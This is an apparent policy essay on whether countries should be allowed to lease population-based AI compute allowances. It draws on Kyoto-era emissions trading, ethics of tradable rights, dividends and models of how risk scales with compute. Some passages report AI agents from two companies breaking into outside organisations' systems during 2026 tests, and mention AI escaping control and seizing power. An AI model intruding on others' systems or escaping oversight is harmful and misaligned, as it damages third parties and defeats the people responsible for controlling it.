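Slovakia lost much of the value of its units in the sale itself, before it could spend any of the proceeds on green projects. In 2008 its environment ministry sold 15 million units to Interblue without a tender or auction. Interblue was a shell company that operated from a garage and had no experience of carbon trading, according to Transparency International's *Emission Trading Scandal in Slovakia*. Journalists found that one of its managers had worked at the ministry. The minister in charge refused to disclose the price.

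OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, found that Slovakia's environment fund received €75.75 million and that a company called Asuka Green Investment paid Interblue €123 million. The difference of about €47 million agrees with the profit reported in *Taraba* (2025) by TASR, the Slovak news agency. Transparency International gives the same number, but in dollars. Interblue kept 38 per cent of what Asuka paid. At the €10 a unit that Poland received in December 2008, Slovakia would have earned about €74 million more.

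Under the contract, Interblue would pay another €1 per unit if Slovakia spent the proceeds on green projects, such as insulating housing, by the end of 2009, according to The Slovak Spectator's *More rot in the Environment Ministry*. This bonus would have been worth €15 million. Interblue argued that Slovakia had never presented a valid scheme, which the ministry denied. SITA's *Prosecution dismisses motion against Interblue Group* reports that the company ceased to exist in December 2009 without having paid.

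The prime minister dismissed the environment minister in May 2009, as Laca reported in *Slovak PM to sack minister over carbon emission deal*. Prosecutors closed an abuse-of-power case because they did not consider the sale illegal. A Swiss company that claimed to be Interblue's successor sued the ministry for €34.6 million in 2016, and Slovakia won the final judgment only in January 2025. The price of the units collapsed during the dispute. Slovakia had promised Interblue another 35 million units and wanted to sell them to someone else, but by 2013 few governments needed any.

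### Latvia and Hungary

Latvia did better. Its Climate Change Financial Instrument spent the income from unit sales on projects chosen through competitions. *Are Funds Intended for Reducing Climate Changes* (2017), by the State Audit Office of Latvia, found that the projects together had cut emissions by 13 per cent more than promised in their applications. About 19 per cent of projects fell short of their promised cuts, by 64,878 tonnes in total. The ministry had not tried to recover money from any of these, and the auditors feared that it might lose €3.8 million invested in 26 of them.

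This is a good result by the scheme's own standard, though applicants had set their own targets and some might have done the work without a grant. The audit did not compare the savings with the number of units Latvia had sold, so it does not show that the projects made up for the buyers' extra emissions. In a later audit, the State Audit Office of Latvia noted that nobody had evaluated whether the scheme was good value for money.

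A second Latvian fund did worse than the first. The same ministry ran it, with money from auctioning allowances in the European carbon market. Between 2013 and 2016 the government spent €68.9 million of the fund's money on other purposes, including childcare, medicines and computers for the ministry. Another €31.9 million went to projects that were expected to reduce emissions by as little as one thirty-fifth as much per euro as the first fund's projects. Almost half of that €31.9 million went to one project that would not reduce emissions at all.

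The country and the ministry were the same, so the difference probably came from the schemes themselves. Latvia had promised foreign buyers in writing that it would spend the income from unit sales on cutting emissions, but it had no such contract for the auction money. The ministry also chose projects differently. The earlier competitions gave more weight to emissions and attracted far more applicants than the scheme could fund, with 303 applications turned down for lack of money. In the later competitions, few of the criteria concerned emissions, and one competition did not assess emissions directly.

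Hungary's experience suggests that buyers' opinions could restrain a government even before it had spent any of the money. Hungary had promised hard greening, then announced that it might use the income from its sales to help with a budget crisis. It soon returned to its original promise, but Aldrich and Koerner write that its reputation for selling high-quality units had already suffered, which mattered because buyers could easily go elsewhere.

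Ukraine also had foreign buyers who demanded green spending, so a contract requiring it was clearly not enough. Latvia measured each project against a stated target and had an independent auditor who published the failures. In Ukraine, campaigners could not find out how officials selected projects or what happened to the money. With only a handful of countries to compare, the effect of these rules is hard to separate from that of better government in general. Latvia also had far less money to spend than Ukraine.

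Buyers of compute allowances might care less than Kyoto's buyers did about how sellers spent the money. Japan and Spain had to persuade voters that buying surplus emission rights helped the climate, and using the money to replace a boiler in Kyiv was at least an attempt to cut emissions. Insulating a school would not offset a larger training run in another country. An American company that needed permission to run its chips would have little reason to ask what the seller did with the payment, so checking how it was spent would fall mainly to the seller's own auditors, parliament and press.

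## Whether payment can stand in for a fair share of compute

Even if a government sold its compute allowance for a good price and spent the money honestly, its citizens might still lack what the allowance was meant to give them. Money can replace the allowance if the purpose was a share of the income from AI, but it is a poorer substitute if the purpose was the ability to build and run AI at home, or a say in how other countries develop it.

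### A ten-year lease

A hypothetical low-income state has 27 million people, about 1/300 of the world's population. Governments freeze the world's AI compute at 30 gigawatts, roughly the total at the start of 2026, and divide the allowances by population. The state may then run 100 megawatts of data centres, enough for 56,000 to 77,000 chips. It has almost no chips, so it leases its whole allowance to an American company for ten years.

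At 10 cents per chip-hour, also an invented price, the allowance would earn between $49 million and $67 million a year. If the two sides settle on a fixed $60 million a year, the state gets $600 million over the ten years, or about $2.20 per person per year. A data centre large enough to use the allowance would cost almost $4 billion, so the state could not have built one even with several times that income.

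### The case for letting countries sell

The state did not have to sign the lease. If using the allowance is worth *u* to the state and a buyer offers *p*, the state can choose whichever is larger:

*value of a saleable allowance* = max(*u*, *p*) ≥ *u*

An allowance that can be sold is therefore worth at least as much to its holder as one that can only be used. For this state, *u* is close to zero in the early years, while $60 million a year could pay for clinics. A foreign government that forbade the lease for the state's own good would be claiming to know the state's needs better than the state does.

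Supporters of equal emission rights made a similar case before Kyoto. In 1989 Michael Grubb proposed dividing tradable permits by adult population, so that governments would not gain permits from a rising birth rate. In *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), the Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain argued that everyone had an equal claim to the capacity of the oceans and land to absorb greenhouse gases. Countries that emitted less than their share could sell the rest to countries that emitted more, so rich countries would have to pay for absorption capacity they had been using for free.

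The philosopher Peter Singer and the policy researcher Alex Evans argued that global emissions trading could earn developing countries tens of billions of dollars, according to Carnegie Council's *Cap and Fair Trade*. Brookings' *Winners and Sinners on Global Warming* reports that American negotiators hoped the chance to make money would persuade developing countries to accept limits. But many governments were suspicious of the idea because they saw cutting pollution as a moral duty.

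Equal shares are harder to justify for compute than for the atmosphere. Nobody built the atmosphere, so nobody has an obvious claim to more of it than anyone else, but companies paid for their chips. In *The Missing Institution*, an essay for the Windfall Trust, Yelizarova bases a universal claim on what went into AI, including public data and knowledge that people accumulated over centuries. This supports a claim to some of the income from AI, but not obviously a claim to run an equal number of chips.

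Permission to compute becomes scarce because governments agree on a cap, not because of anything the chip owners did. A country that accepts the cap gives up its freedom to build as many data centres as it likes later, so it can reasonably ask for a share of that permission in return.

The formula also assumes that being allowed to sell changes nothing else about the state's position, which may be false. If sales were legal, a creditor could refuse new loans unless the state leased out its allowance, and an aid donor or a military ally could apply the same pressure. The state might be better off without the option to sell, much as workers can be better off if the law does not let them sign away their right to a safe workplace.

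### Things that people may not sell

The American economist James Tobin thought that cash was usually the best way to help poor people, but he made an exception for some essential goods. *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (Dimand, 2003) recounts that he wanted these distributed equally outside the market, alongside cash payments to people on low incomes. Tobin gave a lecture with the same title in 1970, in which he discussed goods such as food, medical care, education and votes.

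Votes are the clearest exception. Tobin remarked that any good economics student could prove that a market in votes would benefit both buyers and sellers. The proof would be much the same as the formula above, since a voter who preferred $50 to a vote would gain by selling it. But if rich people could buy enough votes, even people who had refused to sell would lose their equal part in choosing the government. The proof leaves out this loss because it covers only the buyer and seller.

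Wartime rationing resembles a compute cap in that supply is fixed. When meat is scarce, giving poor families money mostly raises its price, so governments hand out equal rations instead. Similarly, if every country were short of compute, giving poor countries money would not create more of it. But people need meat every week, while a country without data centres has no immediate use for permission to run them.

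Tobin's argument therefore applies more readily to the services compute provides than to compute itself. If AI became the normal way to get a medical diagnosis, a government might want to guarantee everyone a diagnosis, but it could buy that service from abroad without having any chips. To justify a ban on selling the allowance, one would have to show that the allowance, like a vote or an education, gives people abilities and influence that they could not easily buy later.

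Some economists who study advanced AI would also restrict sales. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* discusses universal basic capital, under which each person would have a right to part of the income from capital, such as company shares or machines. It warns that these holdings should not be transferable, because people who needed money would sell them to people who already had it, and the policy would stop reducing inequality.

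Russia's privatisation in the 1990s shows the danger. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, but many people knew little about markets and urgently needed cash. Yelizarova describes how they sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, which helped a few businessmen gain control of much of the economy. A similar scheme worked better in Czechoslovakia, and she attributes this to a public education campaign and a more stable economy.

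A ten-year lease is less drastic than selling a voucher, because the state gets its allowance back. But the state would still miss ten years of income if the price rose, and companies that grew large by using the allowance would keep their advantage after the lease ended.

### Buying out of a shared duty

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, argued in *The New York Times* that letting countries buy the right to pollute was like letting people pay to litter. He thought it would remove the stigma from pollution, and that rich countries that paid others to cut emissions for them would weaken the sense of shared sacrifice that cooperation needed. *The Morality of Trading and Purchasing Pollution Emissions Rights* (1997), a reply that defended the trade, dates his article to 15 December 1997.

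Sandel later conceded to his critics that emitting carbon dioxide isn't wrong in itself, since everyone does it by breathing, and that the harm comes from the excess. But he still objected to rich countries handing their obligation to someone else.

The philosopher Robert Goodin compared charges for pollution to indulgences, which the medieval Church sold to sinners who wanted a shorter punishment after death. According to the summary in *Ethics of Tradeable Pollution Rights* (Beder, 1996), he objects that governments have no right to sell permission to destroy nature, because nature does not belong to them. He also objects that payment makes a wrong look acceptable, because polluters who pay a fee can carry on with official approval, whereas those who are fined are being told to stop.

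In reply, Simon Caney and Cameron Hepburn distinguish owning something from having permission to use it. According to *Emissions trading ethics* (Dirix, Peeters and Sterckx, 2016), they regard an emission allowance as a temporary right to use some of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb gases. On this view, the government does not sell any part of the atmosphere, and the cap protects it for later generations. The price is like a hiker's entrance fee to an old forest, which pays for the walk but does not measure the forest's worth.

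This reply works even better for compute. Chips are manufactured goods that people already buy and sell, and running one is not wrong in itself. If a particular use is wrong, such as training a model that nobody can control, buying allowances should not make it legal. Governments would need a separate rule against it, just as most countries forbid dangerous driving however much road tax a driver has paid.

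Goodin also objected to the idea that, because nature can tolerate a few polluters, people should use up all of that tolerance. He summed up this attitude as "We ought to make sure that all those slots are taken". Trade in compute allowances could have this effect, since in the three-bloc example it raised total use from 29 units to the full 100. The strength of the objection depends on how good the reasons are for thinking that 100 units is too many.

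A more serious problem is that trade can undermine shared sacrifice. In that example, it let the United States buy its way out of any cut. Other governments might then see the agreement as a tax that rich countries could easily afford, and become less willing to comply. Power companies in the American sulphur market complied even though they could trade, but they faced a government that could collect heavy fines. An agreement between nations would depend more on goodwill.

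Dirix and colleagues suggest a tax on additional emission allowances that rises with the number a polluter buys, so that large buyers still have to make a considerable sacrifice. If American companies paid such a tax on compute allowances, they would probably buy fewer, and sellers would earn less.

Caney and Hepburn (2011), in *Carbon trading*, conclude that the only successful objections to such trading concern who gains and who loses, and that these call for reforming the market, not abolishing it. *The Morality of Market Mechanisms to Control Pollution* rejects even the claim that selling permission to pollute unfairly favours the rich. Caney and Hepburn's view fits compute better, because the fairness of a sale depends heavily on how negotiators divided the allowances and what alternatives sellers had.

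### Selling because a country is poor

A government that can't pay its nurses isn't entirely free to turn down $60 million for its compute allowance. The usual reply is that a ban on the sale would leave the government just as poor, with one less way to raise money. That is a good reason not to ban sales, but it doesn't make the price fair.

Poverty can lower the price a state accepts even when nobody cheats. Suppose the state wants all its money at once and pays 15 per cent interest on its debts. Ten yearly payments of $60 million are then worth about $301 million to it today. If the company can borrow at 5 per cent, the same payments are worth about $463 million to the company. Both sides would prefer any lump sum between these figures to the yearly payments. A desperate government might accept little more than $301 million, and the company would gain about $160 million from the state's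 poor credit.

Rich buyers also influence what the world's compute is used for. Dirix and colleagues discuss Sandel's point that a price reflects how much people can pay as well as how much they want something. A company selling advertisements might outbid a research institute working on malaria, even if the research would do far more good. The selling country's clinics would be some compensation, but only within that country.

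### Governments and their citizens

If negotiators base each country's allowance on its population, the people counted seem to have a claim to it, but their government would sign the lease. A president with two years left in office could lease out ten years of the allowance for a lump sum and spend it before the next election. Ukraine's experience under Kyoto gives some reason to worry about where the money would go.

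Governments routinely lease out mines and fishing grounds that belong to the nation, so these problems are not unique to compute. A ban on leasing would not remove them. A government that steals from its citizens might use the compute for surveillance, which could leave them worse off than if it had leased the compute to a foreign company and kept the money.

A dividend would bypass the government. Yelizarova proposes a global fund that would make regular payments to individuals, starting with the poorest communities. Alaska makes regular payments on a smaller scale from its oil revenue, typically $1,000 to $2,000 a year to each resident. The state can cut the payment when its budget is tight, because residents do not own the fund. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from its casino revenue. Tribal law protects these payments, and children's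 shares go into trusts until they are adults.

A dividend paid from the lease's $60 million would be tiny. To pay each citizen $1,000 a year, the state would have to charge between $40 and $55 per chip-hour, many times what companies now pay to rent the chip itself. The same would be true of any other country that received its allowance by population. *Plan A*'s dividend of $25,000 or more depends on extraordinarily fast economic growth.

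Paying out a dividend of $2.20 a head could easily use up most of the money, while $60 million in one budget could run a good number of clinics. A dividend makes more sense if allowances become very valuable, which would also strengthen the reasons for keeping the money away from politicians. A government could pay for clinics first and promise by law to give citizens everything above a set amount.

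An equal dividend would not by itself close the income gaps between citizens either. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that adding the same amount to everyone's income leaves the differences unchanged. If one person earns $500 a year and another $5,000, a $200 dividend would help the poorer person far more, but the gap would still be $4,500. The effect on inequality depends mainly on who pays, and under the lease a foreign company would pay.

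### If the share was a share of income

Enough cash can fully replace a share of income, but a fixed fee may soon be unrelated to the allowance's value. The table shows what the state would have earned by leasing its allowance one year at a time, starting at $60 million.

| Change in the market price each year | Total from ten one-year leases | Total from the fixed lease |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | $120 million | $600 million |
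| Stays the same | $600 million | $600 million |
| Rises by 20 per cent | About $1.6 billion | $600 million |
| Rises by 50 per cent | $6.8 billion | $600 million |

A fixed fee would have served Kyoto's sellers very well, since the price of their units fell from about €10 to €0.15 within a few years. Nobody knows which price scenario is most likely for compute allowances. A holder who fixes the price is protected if allowances become worthless, but gives up most of the gain if they become very valuable.

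That gain might come just when the state's people needed it most. *Redistributive Policies* predicts that wages will remain a substantial share of all income as long as some essential tasks still need people, but that this share will shrink towards zero once AI can do them all. Under a tight cap, permission to run chips would probably become very valuable at the same time, but the state would still receive the same $60 million while its citizens lost their wages.

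The same paper recommends tying a basic income to total output or capital, because a fixed payment soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy. If the economy grew 20 per cent a year, a fixed payment that started at 1 per cent of national income would fall to about 0.16 per cent after ten years. Universal basic capital would not need this adjustment, since its holders would receive a share of whatever the capital earned.

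A lease could work similarly if the company paid a percentage of what it earned from the extra compute. But the company would probably know much more than the state about those earnings, and could shift them to another part of its business. A fee linked to the market price of allowances would be easier to check. Either way, the state would share the loss if the price collapsed, so a poor government might also want a guaranteed minimum.

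This state would have difficulty carrying out alone the policies that *Redistributive Policies* considers most effective. A government can tax data centres on its own territory or require their owners to give shares to the public. But if the company uses the allowance in Texas, the state has no power over the machines, and only the contract entitles it to any of the income.

### If the share was meant to build ability

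An allowance might also be meant to help a country develop its own AI. Engineers learn by running large systems, and some later start companies or teach. A country that leases out its whole allowance would have fewer places for them to learn, and ambitious engineers might leave. In ten years the state could use its savings to buy chips, but it would need much longer to build up a workforce of experienced engineers.

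The objection is weaker if the state would not have used the allowance anyway. It had no data centre and could not pay for one. The $600 million in fees would cover about 15 per cent of the cost of using the full allowance, so if the state saved the fees, it could buy about 15 megawatts of machines. But it would have no right to run them until the lease ended.

Ten years may also be too long for a lease, because some countries that lack data centres now could have large ones by 2031. If the state could attract an investor in the fifth year, a ten-year lease might stop the project. Keeping 10% of the allowance would cost the state only $6 million a year and leave it enough for 5,600 to 7,700 chips. That many chips would make a large machine for a country's universities, although the state would still have to find almost $400 million to build it.

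The price of the lease would not reflect everything the state gave up. Dirix and colleagues discuss the difference between a product's price and its benefit to the user, which can be large for a life-saving medicine. A company would pay for what it could earn from the extra computing. If the state's hospitals and schools would become better at using AI over the following thirty years because the state ran its own machines, the company would have no reason to pay for that benefit.

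However, hosting a data centre does not always teach local people much. A foreign company could build one in the state, send its own staff and serve customers elsewhere. Local people might learn less from it than from good software courses, which income from leasing out the allowance could fund. The case for keeping the allowance is strongest when local people would control and use the computing.

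### Payment in models or computing time

The American company could give the state access to its AI models or time on its computers instead of cash. This would be harder to steal, though officials could still give it to their friends or resell it. Access would also help the state if money alone could not buy the best models. Yelizarova expects access to the most capable systems to stay mainly with companies and out of reach for most individuals. A contract could require the company to give access to the state's hospitals and universities.

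If the company sells the same access to anyone, cash is usually better than access, because the state can buy access and spend what is left on something else. A fixed annual payment might buy more AI each year as the price of running models falls. The state could then fall far behind in income while its citizens use more AI than before. But cheap AI would not make up for lost wages if food and housing stayed expensive.

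The contract's value would depend heavily on its wording. Access to one named model might be nearly useless after three years. A right to whatever model the company offered its best customers would keep up with new models, but the company might later restrict that model or stop selling it. A fixed amount of computing time would become more useful as algorithms improved, though the state would need people who knew how to use it.

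None of these payments would make the state independent. The company could cut off access if the two sides fell out, and its government could order it to do so. Copies of the models would be safer than access, since nobody could easily take them back. But a state that had leased out its entire allowance would have no right to run them in any large data centre at home. It would have to rent computers abroad, at prices that would probably include the cost of the scarce allowances it had given up.

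### If the share was meant to give a say

An allowance might also give poor countries influence over how others develop AI. A state could lease its allowance only for medical research, or refuse any company that would not let inspectors in. A state that signs a ten-year lease without such conditions has nothing to withhold until the lease ends. In *Plan A*, that lease would cover almost all of the agreement, which runs from 2029 to 2040. Later income could not give the state a say in decisions already made.

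Like a single vote in a national election, the state's refusal would hardly matter on its own, since the company could lease an allowance from another country. But if governments divided the cap by population, countries other than the United States and China would hold 79 per cent of the allowances, and together they could decide how much computing the largest AI companies did and on what terms. If each country reasoned that its own share was too small to matter and leased it for a small fee, they would lose that power, and the fees would not have compensated them for it.

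A compute allowance may not be the right way to give countries this influence. Negotiators could instead give each country a vote in the body that sets the cap, and let countries sell their allowances but not their votes. The state could then take the $60 million and still vote on the rules. Its vote might not be entirely independent, because a government that relied on one American company for its clinics would think carefully before voting to restrict that company.

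## Whether the risk moves to the buyer

A government that sells its compute allowance avoids the strain that data centres would have put on local power and water supplies, since somebody else will run the chips. But it is still exposed to the dangers of AI that might lead governments to cap compute.

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the same people wherever it is emitted, so Kyoto's traders did not have to consider where a trade moved the harm.

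Even a carbon market has local effects, because burning fuel releases other pollutants along with carbon dioxide. *Do environmental markets cause environmental injustice?* estimates that California's carbon market, which opened in 2013, cut emissions of greenhouse gases, fine particles and nitrogen oxides by 3 to 9 per cent a year at a sample of factories. A factory that bought allowances and burned more fuel would have made its neighbours' air dirtier.

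### Pollution that stays near its source

If a pollutant mainly harms people nearby, trade can do damage without increasing total emissions. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, measured this effect in the American sulphur market. They compared actual emissions in 2002 with a scenario in which every plant emitted what its own allowances covered, including any saved allowances it had drawn on. They used a computer model to trace each plant's emissions to the air people breathed and estimate the resulting deaths, which they valued at $6 million each.

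Trading raised the health damage by $2.1 billion in 1995 dollars, or 1.8 per cent of the total. Sellers tended to be in sparsely populated areas west of the Mississippi, while buyers tended to be in the Midwest and East, where more people lived downwind.

The comparison assumes that sellers would have used their allowances if they could not sell them, but many might not have. Older laws had already forced newer plants to install scrubbers or burn cleaner coal, and on average these plants emitted at less than half the market's target rate. A real ban on trade would probably have left some allowances unused, at least that year, so trade may have done more harm than the $2.1 billion estimate.

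Trading looks better when compared with a uniform limit on emission rates. Chan and colleagues modelled such a limit for 761 of the older generating units, set to produce the same total emissions as trading. Health damage would have been $170 million higher than under trading, and the units would have spent $200 million more on compliance. The researchers warn against comparing the $200 million saving with the $2.1 billion in damage, because the two figures cover different groups of plants.

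Trade also doesn't always push pollution towards the people least able to resist it. Fowlie, Holland and Mansur (2011), in *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?*, studied RECLAIM, a southern California pollution market that began with too many allowances. They matched its facilities with similar ones elsewhere in the state that were still subject to ordinary rules. Emissions at the RECLAIM facilities fell about 20 per cent relative to the others, and the researchers could not detect a difference in this fall between neighbourhoods with different incomes or racial make-up.

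Later work on the same market found some differences between groups. Mansur and Sheriff (2019), in *Do Pollution Markets Harm Low Income and Minority Communities?*, concluded that every group was better off than it would have been under ordinary rules, but that white and richer residents did relatively well. Grainger and Ruangmas (2017), in *Who Wins from Emissions Trading?*, modelled how the wind carries pollution instead of assuming that it spreads evenly around each plant. They found that richer areas got larger reductions than poorer areas with a similar racial make-up. Black residents gained and Hispanic residents lost relative to white residents with similar incomes.

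Regulators can account for location by requiring buyers in crowded areas to hand over more allowances per tonne emitted. In *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, Muller and Mendelsohn (2009) estimate that such exchange rates would have saved between $310 million and $940 million a year in the sulphur market. Setting similar rates for compute would require knowing which of its harms depend on location.

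### Electricity and water

A data centre needs electricity, land and often water for cooling. The place that hosts the machines bears these burdens, and it may not be in the buyer's country. The American company in the ten-year lease could draw the extra 100 megawatts from the Texan grid, or from the Malaysian grid if it rents a data centre there.

The seller had no data centre, so it has no burden to transfer. Leasing out its allowance creates a new burden in Texas or Malaysia. By contrast, when a coal plant in the American West cut its emissions to sell allowances, its neighbours got cleaner air.

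Local burdens are the easiest of compute's harms to manage, because the host government can act without the seller's help. It can refuse permission to build, charge more for water or make the company pay for new power lines. It can also tax the data centre and spend the money on the people who live beside it.

### Military and economic power

Buyers can also use compute to gain power over other countries, creating a risk that falls mostly on others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how a country that reached superintelligence first might dominate the rest. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find an enemy's missile submarines or enable missile defences to stop every missile, which would make the enemy's nuclear weapons useless as a deterrent.

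Others doubt that any lead would be so decisive. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligent AI, and some analysts expect that spies would soon end any advantage by stealing it. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to attack in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two rivals could each believe they would win.

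This kind of risk depends on how much compute a country has relative to its rivals, so a third country that sells allowances to one of two rivals endangers the other. Rivals of equal strength are not necessarily safe either, since each may think that one more purchase would put it ahead.

How a trade affects the seller's security depends on its relations with the buyer. A close ally of the United States might feel safer if American companies had more compute. A country on bad terms with the buyer would be paid to strengthen a possible enemy. A buyer that grew powerful enough might also not return the allowance when the lease ended.

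Citizens of the buying country could suffer too. The AI Futures Project warns that even if companies make AI obey them, a tiny group of people could end up controlling the world's only superintelligent AI systems for some months. Most Americans would not belong to that group, even if an American company had bought the allowances.

### Catastrophes that reach everyone

The worst outcomes would spread regardless of who owned the chips. A virus designed with AI's help would cross borders, and an AI system that escaped its developer's control could copy itself to computers abroad. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) observes that both the winners and losers of an AI race would suffer such a catastrophe. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls existential risk non-excludable, meaning no country can exempt itself from it.

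Several incidents in 2026 showed, on a much smaller scale than a catastrophe, that AI can cause harm outside the place where its compute is located. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations during tests. These incidents are not evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but the location of the developers' machines did not protect the victims, and an attack over the internet can reach another country as easily as a nearby target.

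Catastrophic risk resembles carbon dioxide in that moving the source does not move the harm. Unlike a single tonne of carbon dioxide, though, a single training run might matter a lot. The harm may be worse for the seller than for the buyer, because a poor country with few hospitals could lose a larger share of its people in a pandemic than the rich country whose company trained the model.

A buyer may have little reason to hold back. *Strategic Preemption* explains why with a model of a race in which catastrophe hurts everyone equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coming first is worth 100 to a company and coming second is worth 20, and that whoever wins creates a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each company loses 500. The expected loss is 50 whoever wins, so a company can expect 50 if it wins and −30 if it loses. Winning is better by 80, and the difference would still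 be 80 if each company lost 5,000 in a catastrophe.

The shared loss cancels out only if the rival would create the same danger. If holding back would prevent the danger, the company has a reason to do so. In a close race, though, the price companies would pay for extra allowances would probably reflect the prize for winning but little of the danger.

### Whether trade changes the total

A sale that leaves the risk with everyone could still make it larger or smaller. One way to reason about this is to add up the risk that each user of compute creates:

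*total risk* = Σ *sᵢ* × *f*(*cᵢ*)

Here *cᵢ* is the compute that user *i* runs and *f* describes how danger grows with compute. The safety factor, *sᵢ*, is lower for a more careful user.

Suppose three equally careful users have 10 units each and would use them all. If two sell 9 units each to the third, the split changes from 10/10/10 to 28/1/1, while total compute stays at 30. The effect of this trade depends entirely on *f*. Numbers in the table are comparable only within a row.

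| How each user's risk grows | Risk at 10/10/10 | Risk at 28/1/1 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to compute | 30 | 30 |
| With the square of compute | 300 | 786 |
| With the square root of compute | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| Fixed risk of 100 for each user with at least 10 units | 300 | 100 |

If risk rises with the square of a developer's compute, the sale more than doubles the total risk. If every large developer instead poses the same fixed risk, the sale cuts the total by two thirds, because only one large developer remains.

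A careful buyer could offset some of the risk from concentrating compute. If risk grows in proportion to compute, the sale lowers total risk whenever the buyer is even slightly more careful than the sellers. If risk grows with the square of compute, the sale lowers it only if the buyer's safety factor is below about 0.29 when the sellers' is 1, so the buyer must be about three and a half times as safe.

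The example also assumes that the sellers would have used their allowances, but most holders of a compute surplus would not. If each seller would have used only 1 unit, the sale both concentrates compute and raises the total from 12 units to 30. Squared risk rises from 102 to 786, and even proportional risk rises from 12 to 30. Only the fixed risk stays the same, because the buyer was already a large developer.

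The sale may also change safety factors. Rendall and colleagues fear that rivals in a race would cut back on precautions, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests by its title that falling behind leads a country or company to do this. If American companies bought most of the world's spare allowances, Chinese companies might take more risks to keep up. The sale could therefore raise the total risk even if the buyer had an excellent safety record.

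A single safety factor also hides that a user can be safe in one way and dangerous in another. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that technical work on making AI follow human intentions removes only the risk that AI itself seizes power. Criminals or governments could still misuse it, and people could gradually hand over so many decisions to it that they lost control of society. Reducing one danger may even increase another, since an AI system that reliably obeys its user also obeys a user who wants to build a weapon.

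Adding up the risks works well when each is small and independent of the others. If three developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 per cent, close to the 6 per cent given by addition. If all three used the same flawed safety method, they would tend to fail together, and having fewer developers would reduce the danger by less than the sum implies.

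### How danger grows with compute

Research on AI training gives some support to several of these patterns. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that a model's error rate falls smoothly as its developer uses more compute, but its abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations and kept improving with scale. If the ability to design a dangerous virus appeared in the same way at 20 units of compute, a user with 28 units could reach it, but three users with 10 units each could not.

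Some researchers think these jumps come from how people score the tests. A test that gives no credit for a nearly correct sum will show a sudden improvement even if the model has been getting steadily closer. But for many dangerous tasks, only complete success matters. A virus design that almost works may harm nobody, so a sudden jump in complete successes could still mean a sharp increase in danger.

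The smooth curve for error supports the opposite conclusion. Each further reduction in error takes a larger increase in compute, so if danger followed error closely, the first few units of compute would add the most risk. A sale that concentrated compute would then lower total risk, as in the square-root row of the table.

Risk may grow in proportion to compute when people use existing models to do harm. Twice as many copies of a chatbot can send twice as many fraudulent messages. Yet many such schemes need too little compute for a national cap to affect them. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds, from data on more than 5,000 published models, that the model size needed for competitive test scores fell as much as tenfold in a year. The researchers also simulated several harmful campaigns and concluded that many could run on consumer hardware.

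A fixed risk for each developer is plausible because every developer has its own models to guard and its own staff who can make mistakes. Agents from two leading companies broke into outside systems in the same year, which suggests that such failures are not limited to one careless firm. These incidents are not enough to determine how large the fixed risk is or whether it would stay the same as a developer grew.

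Having few developers also worsens the danger of concentrated power. AI Futures Project would let dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier. Its plan depends on making all AI research public, so that countries can see what the others are doing and advance slowly together. Without that openness, having dozens of developers might just add competitors to a race. But the group also doubts that a winner would have much of a lead or would slow down voluntarily for safety, so it would not rely on a single large buyer to act responsibly.

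To use the formula, regulators would also need a measure of compute that tracks danger reasonably well. European law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) consider training compute the best measure available before a model's release, because it is easier to estimate and check than the alternatives. They recommend using it to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination.

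They also find that the link between training compute and ability has weakened. Developers now get better results by letting a model run longer on each answer or by training it on material that other models generated. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a system that makes many attempts. Existing thresholds do not count the extra computation, but a national allowance could, since it would cover inference as well as training.

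Even so, a unit of compute would count the same under an allowance whatever it was used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that adapting a finished model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train it. It also quotes Hooker, a critic of fixed compute thresholds, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". In the 28/1/1 split, a user with 1 unit could be very dangerous if it stole the model the largest user had trained. Sastry and colleagues add that some specialised models could have dangerous abilities without needing much compute.

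The squared pattern probably fits best when a buyer puts its purchases into one training run larger than any before, because nobody knows which abilities will appear. Proportional risk seems closer to the truth when a buyer wants to serve more customers with a well-tested model. The same sale could therefore be fairly harmless or quite dangerous depending on how the buyer used the allowance, and the seller might not know which.

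### Whether the seller shares the blame

Suppose the state that leased out its 100 megawatts learns that someone used the American company's new model to help make a virus. The state supplied no chips, engineers or instructions. The person who made the virus and the company that failed to prevent it deserve most of the blame. But the company could not legally have done the extra computing without somebody's allowance.

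The difference the state made depends on how tight the cap was. Under a tight cap, such as 60 units in the three-bloc example, each unit a seller withheld would have reduced computing by one unit, but under a loose cap, such as 150 units, another seller would have supplied a unit instead.

A seller under the loose cap can therefore say that refusing to sell would have changed nothing. Every other seller can say the same, although the company could not have bought the allowances if all of them had refused. The excuse is stronger for a state that tried and failed to get other sellers to agree on conditions than for one that never tried.

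What the seller could have foreseen matters too. *The role of compute thresholds* suggests that courts could use compute when deciding whether harm was foreseeable under tort law, which governs compensation for injuries. By extension, a state that sold allowances for the largest training run in history would have had more warning than one that sold allowances for a few thousand chips to answer customers' questions. The article does not discuss governments that sell permission to compute, so an agreement would need its own rule.

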